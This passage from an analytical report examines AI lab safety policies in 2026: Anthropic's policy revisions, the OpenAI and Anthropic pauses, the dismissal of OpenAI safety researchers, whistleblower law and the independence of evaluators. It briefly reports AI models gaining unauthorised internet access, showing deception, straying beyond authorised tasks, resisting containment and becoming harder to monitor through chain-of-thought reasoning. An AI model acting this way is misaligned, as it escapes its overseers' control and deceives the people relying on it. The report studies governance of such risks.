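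This definition is defensible, but the timing was awkward. The revision took effect on 8 July, and METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold by a week later.

Anthropic's statements about the threshold changed quickly in the autumn, when it was preparing to sell shares. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the sequence. Anthropic first warned in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it announced in a second amendment that the company had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that the last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about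 the direction of the company's research.

Anthropic did not have to stop anything as a result. Under version 3.0, reaching the threshold commits it to security research, detailed records of its AI development, regular checks on its models' behaviour, stronger internal attacks on its own safeguards, and risk reports with outside review. Under version 2.2, it would have needed security against state-backed attackers before training or deploying a model that dramatically accelerated progress. Without that security, it would have had to pause, use the policy's exception or conclude that the model had not reached the threshold.

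Critics can therefore say that Anthropic removed the promise less than nine months before keeping it would have started to hurt the company. Karnofsky's argument counters this criticism, since the company might never have made the announcement if it had led to a pause. His argument has some merit, but Anthropic had other reasons to be candid that November, because METR had just published its estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

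### The pauses of autumn 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had already paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI reported that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Management appears to have chosen the September pause in response to an accident and written stricter rules afterwards.

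OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra looks more like a company applying a standard. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from OpenAI's published framework, which leaves the final judgement to the company. The commercial damage was probably limited, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

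Anthropic's decisions were the most clearly voluntary. When it announced on 30 November that it was delaying its next model, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", Ortutay reports. Nolan adds that the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The RSP requires a delay in two situations, but neither seems to have applied to the training or to the pause on general releases that Eadicicco reported, because Anthropic had no clear lead and little evidence that its rivals had contained the risk. Since April, the policy had expressly allowed the company to pause in other circumstances.

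These decisions are better evidence of good faith than an untested written promise. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded from the company's filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that it would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Anthropic's decision to begin a delay alone counts against that reading, though it doesn't show that the company would accept a much longer delay.

The pauses also partly support Anthropic's case for flexibility. The policies written between 2023 and 2025 mostly required companies to stop when a model became capable of something dangerous. In 2026 OpenAI stopped because a model gained access it should not have had, and held back a model because it behaved badly in tests. Anthropic delayed to improve its security and alignment. A company that only followed its old thresholds might have continued in all three cases. But a company can have firm rules and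 still use its judgement. Rules matter most when managers would prefer to continue, and none of these pauses shows what OpenAI or Anthropic would do in that situation.

### What would make a policy a commitment

A public safety promise has some force even if the company can withdraw it. Anthropic says its old Responsible Scaling Policy led it to build better filters against weapons requests, and it had to explain itself publicly when it dropped the pause commitment. Thomas Hobbes's standard in *Leviathan* is therefore too strict. He wrote that someone who "is bound to himself only is not bound", because whoever can bind can also release, which would mean that no safety framework a company can rewrite is a commitment.

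The embarrassment of breaking a promise costs a company only so much, though. Suppose that a pause costs a company $2 billion a month in lost business, and that breaking its promise to pause would cost it $500 million in lost trust. On those figures alone, pausing for more than about a week would cost more than breaking the promise. If the promise has to hold for longer, the company needs a reason besides its reputation to keep it.

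One remedy is to require an outsider's consent before a company changes a safety promise. A company that borrows money usually cannot change the terms of its bonds unless enough of the lenders agree, which helps persuade people to lend. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the RSP propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto under the policy. A veto might not be enough, since Mowshowitz reads the share filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. The outsider would also need a say over the definitions, because a company can weaken a promise without rewording it by changing what counts as crossing the threshold.

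A notice period would be easier to accept. Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its safety policy by the day it takes effect, and version 3.0 took effect on the day the company announced it. With 90 days' notice, employees could object, customers and investors could ask questions, and legislators could decide whether to act before the old promise lapsed. Companies would object that they need to correct bad rules quickly, so the notice period could apply only to changes that weaken a safeguard.

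Making safety promises legally binding is the strongest remedy, but current law does this only in part. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. It can still change the framework, but must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Anthropic also meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, which Calvin criticised as weaker, so a court might not treat a breach of the RSP as a breach of the law.

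Amodei now wants a law that would block companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security improve to match. The law would resemble the promise Anthropic dropped in February, but it would apply to everyone and the government could enforce it. This fits the company's argument that nobody should have to pause alone. For now, Amodei offers a personal assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but outsiders have no way to tell when its leaders have reached that belief.

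Amodei describes the steps announced in November as ones "we hope to formalize over time". When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, the July version of the RSP was still current, and it was written months before the company decided to delay its next model. The delay is therefore still voluntary, and the company's managers can end it when they choose.

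## Whether people inside can speak about risk

If Anthropic's managers ended their delay before the safety work was finished, the company's employees would probably be the first to know. Staff also see which warnings managers overruled, whether a safety team got the computing power it needed, and what happened between a bad test result and a release. A company has good reasons to keep some of this private, but it can also use confidentiality rules to hide things that would embarrass it.

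### What employees know, and why companies restrict it

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tried out an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without waiting for approval from the safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Outsiders who score companies on safety could not have learned of the episode from a system card.

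William Saunders, who had also left OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee that September. Saunders (2024) said he resigned because he no longer believed the companies would make responsible decisions by themselves. He argued that the public and the scientific community must help decide how to handle a technology that puts everyone at risk, which they can do only if someone tells them what is happening.

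Insiders can also be wrong. A researcher may know one team's work well but not know why managers made a decision, and someone who has just lost a job may be angry. Insiders' claims are most useful when someone with access can check them, as Microsoft eventually did.

Companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. Safety staff in particular handle information that could do harm, such as ways to get past a model's filters on biological weapons. They also need to trust one another, because few people will write frankly about a model's flaws if they expect colleagues to leak their comments to the press.

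But frankness can also cost a company money, since plaintiffs, regulators and rival sales teams can use an employee's account of a safety problem. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind managers had tightened the vetting of research papers and could hold back commercially valuable ones for six months.

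Sometimes the same fact is both a trade secret and a safety warning. Researchers monitor many models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. On 1 September 2026 The Information reported on a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concerns it had raised, including that such designs could make models harder to monitor. Competitors and outside safety researchers would both want to know about such a technique, for different reasons. A rule that forbids staff to discuss unreleased designs would stop them from telling either group, even if the rule wasn't meant to suppress warnings.

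### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026) and that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

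A week later the three published a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They explained their dismissals in the letter and in posts on X, and their accounts are quite different.

Korbak said that OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his account of the head of safety telling him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and of a security guard then taking his badge and walking him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the letter, the three add that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, which had no precedent, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood at the time.

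Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not, and she could not remove it herself. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

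Balesni had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models easy to monitor, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers because they put safety ahead of its short-term business interests.

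The three also denied being the source for The Information's article, which they said had undermined their work on limits that companies could agree on. They mentioned a rumour about a shared board-level memo and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

Korbak and colleagues, who did not seek their jobs back, asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators access close to an employee's, and to avoid making its models harder to monitor while it relies on monitoring for safety. They also asked the company to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns inside and outside it, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

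OpenAI replied on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. The company's research leaders said their investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (quoted in Welborn, 2026, *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot*). OpenAI told Fortune that there had been a number of violations but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

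### What nobody outside can check

OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled, who received it, which policies they broke, whether any harm followed, or what lies "beyond" the letter. It may have good reasons, since a detailed charge could reveal the information it wants to protect or lead to a lawsuit. The researchers also chose what to tell, and they have an interest in looking careful. Outsiders therefore cannot know whether the dismissals were fair.

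The two sides may disagree less about what happened than they seem to. "He mishandled sensitive information" and "he was talking to METR" could describe the same conversation. They clearly disagree about the rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say some of them did not exist yet. OpenAI could settle much of this without revealing any secrets by publishing the relevant policies with the dates on which staff received them. If the rule on talking to evaluators was in force before Korbak's conversations with METR, his defence is much weaker. If it came afterwards, OpenAI's claim that its policies were clear is hard to sustain in his case. Wang's case depends on other records, such as her requests to the IT department.

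OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking confidential information, as The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said he had angered managers with a memo to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied dismissing him over his security concerns. In *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz found the story troubling if true, but warned that it was only Aschenbrenner's side and might leave things out.

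There was another unresolved dispute in February 2026, over OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. A series of such cases is more worrying than any single case, but it does not prove retaliation. Safety researchers handle secrets and talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so some would probably break the rules on sharing information even at a company that welcomed criticism.

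The dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking about risk, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. A researcher might hold $3 million in shares that she would lose if dismissed, and think that a frank call to an outside evaluator carries a 5% chance of dismissal. Her expected loss from the call is $150,000, so she might reasonably leave it to somebody else. If she knew exactly what she was allowed to say, the risk could fall to almost nothing, so vague rules can deter people from speaking even when managers do not intend them to.

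OpenAI brought METR back as an embedded evaluator in November, so one of the fears expressed in the letter did not come true. The contracts from that month also meet part of the request for clearer rules, though the rules they set restrict conversations between assessors and staff.

### Three earlier disputes

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the dangers of large language models, including their environmental cost and the biases they learn from text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and was submitted too late for a proper review. Gebru set conditions for complying and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. Google ended her employment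 immediately and said it was accepting her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her.

More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how Gebru's departure had made some staff doubt their place at the company, and Google promised to change how it handled sensitive departures and reviewed research. In February 2021 it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader and a co-author of the paper, for moving confidential files outside the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The paper appeared that March and, because of Google's objections, reached far more readers than it otherwise would have.

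In October 2023, while Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board, she and two colleagues at CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about costly signals. They praised Anthropic for holding back its Claude model and wrote that the release of ChatGPT had set off a rush in which other companies cut corners. Sam Altman complained that such criticism from a director could harm OpenAI, especially while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis, and The New York Times reported that Altman then discussed removing her.

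A chief executive can reasonably object when a director publicly praises a competitor. But OpenAI's board governed a non-profit whose first duty was to its mission, so a director also had reason to say that a launch had made the industry less careful. The dispute was one of several that led the board to dismiss Altman in November for not being consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and Toner left the board. In March 2024, after a law firm had reviewed these events, OpenAI announced a whistleblower hotline.

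In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. It forbade them to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused and expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to the shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company then released most former employees from the agreement.

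In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it mostly covers illegal acts and many of the risks from AI came from conduct that was still legal. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism of their handling of risk, and to tolerate public warnings from staff when other channels had failed. Only seven of the thirteen gave their names, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. OpenAI answered that it valued rigorous debate and already had a hotline, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

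Members of Congress were not satisfied. In a letter released by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked whether OpenAI itself followed the strict policies against retaliation that it required of its suppliers. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan also wrote to ask about its protections for whistleblowers. Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. In July 2024 one of its founders acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns. That October the company pledged in its RSP not to use such terms to discourage anyone from raising safety concerns publicly.

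### Leaving, and speaking without a name

Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and then gave testimony. Very few people can compare the two companies from the inside. Resigning also adds some weight to a warning, because it usually means giving up a large salary and any unvested shares. But people who leave lose access the same day, so their knowledge of the models can be out of date within months, and the company can say it has since fixed the problem.

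Staff who stay often speak anonymously. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, others wanted training to stop, and some were debating whether future models should stay inside the company permanently. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

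The report is important because these employees have used models that no outsider can test. It is also hard to weigh, because "many" could mean thirty people or a thousand, and reporters are more likely to hear from worried employees than from contented ones. Six days later Anthropic announced its training delay and its pause on releases, but there is no public evidence that its staff's doubts prompted either.

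An open petition at least lets outsiders count how many people signed. Earlier in the autumn, 394 OpenAI employees had signed one called *Pacing the Frontier*, using a term that, according to the letter, Wang had coined. Signing is easier in a large group, since a company cannot dismiss 394 people without severely damaging itself. But a petition has to be general enough for hundreds of people to agree on, so it will rarely contain the kind of detail that Kokotajlo gave about India. A company that believed the Axios report was misleading could invite an outside body to run an anonymous survey and publish the questions and response rate. This would measure how common such doubts are better than a petition does.

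The public record contains much less from Chinese labs. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a state-organised conference in November 2025 that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He was warning about jobs, not criticising his employer. Earlier that year The Information had reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely because the company's owner was holding their passports. The lack of public complaints from such a company is very weak evidence that its staff have none.

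### When researchers criticise a rival

An employee who criticises a competitor usually risks much less than one who criticises their own employer. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and within days the company released Grok 4 without a system card. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor working on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", though he said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their release practices but at least tested their models for safety and documented the results.

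Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. His reply exposed a weakness in the criticism. Barak and Marks could see no more of xAI's internal work than other outsiders, so although they knew what a competent lab would have done, they couldn't tell whether xAI had done it. Their complaint about documentation was still correct, since the public had no results to read. xAI published a model card in August. The criticism may have helped, although the company was also preparing to comply with new European rules.

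Competitors gain when a rival looks careless, so the best evidence in such a dispute is a fact that anyone can verify, like a missing document. Marks was also more believable because he admitted that his own company had problems. Companies may also discourage their staff from criticizing rivals. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation against OpenAI, although a person close to the company said that DeepMind does not block papers about security flaws. If every lab blocked such criticism, the people best able to spot a rival's bad practices would be unable to publish what they found.

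### What the protections cover

OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns recognises that employees may report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general. Since April 2024, they have also had a 24-hour anonymous line. The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some reports reach a board committee. The policy separates raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, but the hardest cases involve both. A 2016 federal law helps a little by protecting people who confidentially give a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected breach of the law. It does not protect someone who gives the same secret to a journalist.

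When a former employee goes to the public instead, the company can take legal action, as Meta did against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook. Her memoir *Careless People*, published in March 2025, is mostly about the company's politics, its dealings with China and its treatment of teenagers, with very little about AI. Meta called it false and went to an arbitrator, who ordered her to stop promoting it because she had signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left in 2017. The arbitrator did not decide whether her claims were true. Under the agreement, she could owe $50,000 for each breach. She still testified to a Senate subcommittee in April. The order did not bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller. Few former employees have a publisher, though, and a researcher with a narrower story would probably have given in.

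California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written with AI risk in mind. It forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a danger or to use contracts to stop them. It is one of several laws that might help an employee, and they differ a good deal:

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and some colleagues who can investigate |
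| The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of publicly traded companies and of their contractors | Suspected fraud against shareholders | Federal agencies, Congress and supervisors |
| The EU's whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | The company, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |

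SB 53 also requires the largest developers to set up an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and brief directors and officers every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. In a dispute like OpenAI's, the company would then have to present its evidence in court instead of referring to it in a post on X.

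But SB 53 might not have protected the three researchers. Their letter describes conversations with METR, other companies, managers and board members, but no report to a government authority. The law does not protect employees for what they tell METR or other companies. It can protect them for what they tell managers, but only if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the act or creating a catastrophic danger, which the act defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A researcher who correctly believes that a new design will make models somewhat harder to monitor may not meet that standard. SB 53 may also not protect an engineer outside the safety teams who notices a problem, though California's general law still protects employees who report illegal acts.

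Since Anthropic went public in November, employees who believe it misled investors about the safety of its models have been able to report this with federal protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act protects reports about danger only if shareholders were deceived about it, so it would pose little legal risk to a company that accurately described a reckless plan in its prospectus.

Of the three, only the European directive expressly protects some disclosures to the public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. It mainly helps people who work in Europe, such as staff at Mistral and at the American companies' European offices, but most of the people who train the strongest models work in California.

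In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements, introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would fill some of these gaps. It would cover contractors as well as employees throughout the United States, and would stop companies from using contracts or forced arbitration to remove these protections. It would also protect reports about security flaws and failures to respond to a substantial danger, even where no law had been broken. As introduced, the bill protects only reports to regulators, Congress and people inside the company, so an employee would still need the employer's permission to take the same concern to an outside evaluator.

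## Whether the judges are independent

Employees are not the only people who can lose something by criticising a lab. Evaluators can lose their access, campaigners their donors, and researchers the chance of a well-paid job. Four kinds of tie can bend a verdict on a company:

- Money: a judge who depends on a company, or on people whose wealth depends on it, has a reason to be lenient. Money from a rival is a reason to be harsh.
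- Access: a judge who needs the company's permission to work has a reason to be lenient, so as to be invited back.
- Careers: someone who hopes to work for the company has a reason to be lenient. Former employees may go easy on old friends, or be harsh because they left on bad terms.
- Commitment to a cause: a judge who has already argued that nobody should build superintelligence has a reason to be harsh on every company that tries.

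Readers can use a judge's ties to predict the likely direction of any error, though the verdict may still be right. A verdict that goes against the judge's own interests deserves extra trust.

### Who pays the judges

METR has taken no funding from AI companies and says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier labs. An undated post by its founder in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* describes a looser rule, which allowed gifts from lab employees other than senior decision-makers as long as those gifts made up less than half of METR's funding. METR does use a lot of free tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and several labs have given it free access for research even when it was not evaluating them. METR could probably buy the tokens with the money it has raised, but it can't buy access to unreleased models, so it depends on the labs more for that access.

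Transluce, which is now assessing OpenAI, takes more money from people at the labs and is unusually open about it. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* states that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. If this money has any effect, it would probably make Transluce a little harsh on OpenAI and a little soft on Anthropic. As of November 2026, Transluce had done no paid evaluations, though its policy allows them if it discloses the payment. The policy also bars staff from evaluating a developer in which they have a significant financial interest.

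Readers can't take a judge's ties to a company into account unless they know about them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done very well on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch then revealed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract had kept it from saying so earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Epoch now publishes every donation of $70,000 or more. Its *Our funding* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, in October 2026.

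Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also helped fund Apollo Research when it started in 2023, and gave the Center for AI Safety more than $9 million in 2022 and 2023. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. One of its co-founders, Holden Karnofsky, led the rewrite of Anthropic's RSP and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

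*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes connections like these. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about an environmental inspector with the same ties to BP and Shell. METR has a policy telling its staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust an assessment materially less, and Bak-Coleman thinks this test should apply to the whole arrangement.

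The comparison with oil is a fair warning about appearances but weaker evidence of actual bias, because a donor's influence probably shrinks with each step between the donor and the report. The Center for AI Safety took Moskovitz's money and still led the protest against Anthropic. A bigger worry may be that so many groups rely on the same few donors, because if those donors overlook a problem, nobody else may have the money to investigate it.

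The Future of Life Institute's largest gift was $665 million in cryptocurrency, by Politico's valuation, from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants in 2015, and its reviewers have since given his company, xAI, a failing grade. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and the reviewers rank Anthropic first. SaferAI has a more direct tie to G42, a company it scores, because it helped write G42's framework.

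### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

On 18 September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published a letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. It states that embedded evaluators should not be owned or governed by a frontier lab, take payment that depends on their findings, or have "other significant commercial business" with the lab. The signatories included two of the AI Safety Index's reviewers, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, as well as SaferAI's director and a member of METR's policy staff.

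The same day, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

Accenture already did a great deal of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group, training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and joint products for banks, hospitals and governments. Anthropic called Accenture's use of its programming tool, Claude Code, its "largest ever deployment". The two companies have since launched a security product, Cyber.AI, which Accenture advertises on its website.

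Four weeks after choosing Accenture, Anthropic published its own criteria in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly meet the financial part. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would add only about 0.3% a year to the firm's annual revenue of about $70 billion. Operational independence is harder to claim, because tens of thousands of Accenture's developers use Claude Code. Accenture clearly fails the Forum's test, which covers significant business of any kind. It has also trained a large number of consultants to sell Claude, so a report that Claude was unsafe would embarrass it.

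Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said the money should come from a pool or from government, and that it was paying directly because neither existed yet. That answers the objection to the fee but doesn't address the joint products.

Another large firm might not have been much more independent. KPMG, one of the four biggest accounting firms, has its own partnership around Claude, which is the subject of *Big Four consulting has 2 AI nightmares* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Deloitte has made Claude available to hundreds of thousands of staff. METR is also working inside Anthropic, so readers will be able to compare the findings of a judge that sells Claude with those of one that doesn't. If Accenture consistently finds less cause for concern than METR, its commercial interest in Claude will be a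 likely reason.

### Job offers and old employers

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research appeared two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Citing METR's own disclosures, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one of the evaluators had been in talks with Anthropic about a job. The team was small, so one person could have had a real influence on the study.

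METR had nevertheless answered "No" to a checklist question about whether any evaluator also worked for the company. The answer was correct because the checklist is part of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, which covers only jobs held at the time. Scientific journals require more. *PNAS*, for example, counts any competing interest from the previous 48 months. To METR's credit, it disclosed the talks anyway, and its findings were more alarming than Anthropic's public statements, whereas someone seeking a job there would want to report less alarming ones.

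Bak-Coleman gives two examples involving OpenAI. Luke Hewitt did consulting work for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated one of its models. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and is credited on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention his old job. Wired had reported that Cunningham left because he thought OpenAI's economic research was turning into advocacy. His history with OpenAI could have made him too harsh as easily as too kind, so readers needed to know about it.

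Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, received an investment from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic in April 2025. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a stake like this but does not forbid it, and the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing medical guidelines. An expert with ties to the company whose drug is under discussion, or to one of its competitors, may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendation. An AI evaluator could similarly let people with ties to a lab or its competitors explain how the lab works while others write the conclusions. Because so few qualified people are available, this is more realistic than excluding everyone who has ever worked at a lab.

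### Campaigners who also give grades

Three of the Future of Life Institute's leaders, including its chair, signed the November statement against Anthropic. The institute also organised the call to prohibit superintelligence that counts towards a company's grade in its Index. Two of the Index's seven reviewers run campaign groups. The institute lists one of them, Sneha Revanur, as the founder and president of Encode. Nathan Calvin, who wrote the October list of complaints about Anthropic, also works there. The other, David Krueger, signed the November statement and founded a group called Evitable.

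The panel ranked Anthropic first even though these commitments would be expected to lower its grade, which makes the ranking more believable. This does little to show that the grades themselves are at the right level, because a panel that thinks the whole industry is reckless could mark down all nine companies without changing their order. Grading against an absolute standard does not solve this, since the reviewers' views about the danger affect how high they set that standard.

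Using several reviewers gives only limited protection against a biased one. Suppose one of seven reviewers thought a company deserved a B (3.0) in every domain but gave it an F (0) instead. The company's overall score would fall by 0.43, which is more than Anthropic's 0.38 lead over OpenAI. There is no sign that anyone did this, but outsiders couldn't tell because individual grades are confidential. The institute could publish the grades without names, or it could use the median grade in each domain instead of the average, so that one extreme grade would matter much less.

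The institute publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, which is a better safeguard because a reader who distrusts the panel can use it to grade the companies again. But the institute's staff chose the indicators and gathered that evidence, and few readers will work through more than 100 pages to check a company's grade.

### Pressure on the critics

Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety led the November statement, has claimed that AI safety groups privately supported it but feared losing relationships or funding. He named no groups, so outsiders cannot check the claim. It also suits him, because it explains why some names are missing from the statement.

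There are reasons to take doubts about the evaluators' independence seriously. Anthropic's employees were already major donors to Transluce before Anthropic went public. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and a group that works on AI safety could reasonably hope for some of it. The website of *The MisAnthropic Statement* lists nobody from METR, Apollo Research or Transluce among its prominent signatories. But evaluators who were about to publish findings on these companies had a good reason not to sign, whatever they thought privately, and some may have disagreed with the statement, so the missing names don't show which explanation is right.

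Hendrycks also has ties to AI companies. He has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, for a salary of one dollar and no equity. He co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, and gave up his stake in 2024 after critics said he could profit from SB 1047, a bill his centre's political arm was sponsoring. He removed the financial motive in both cases, but his connection to xAI remains and would push him towards being hard on Anthropic.

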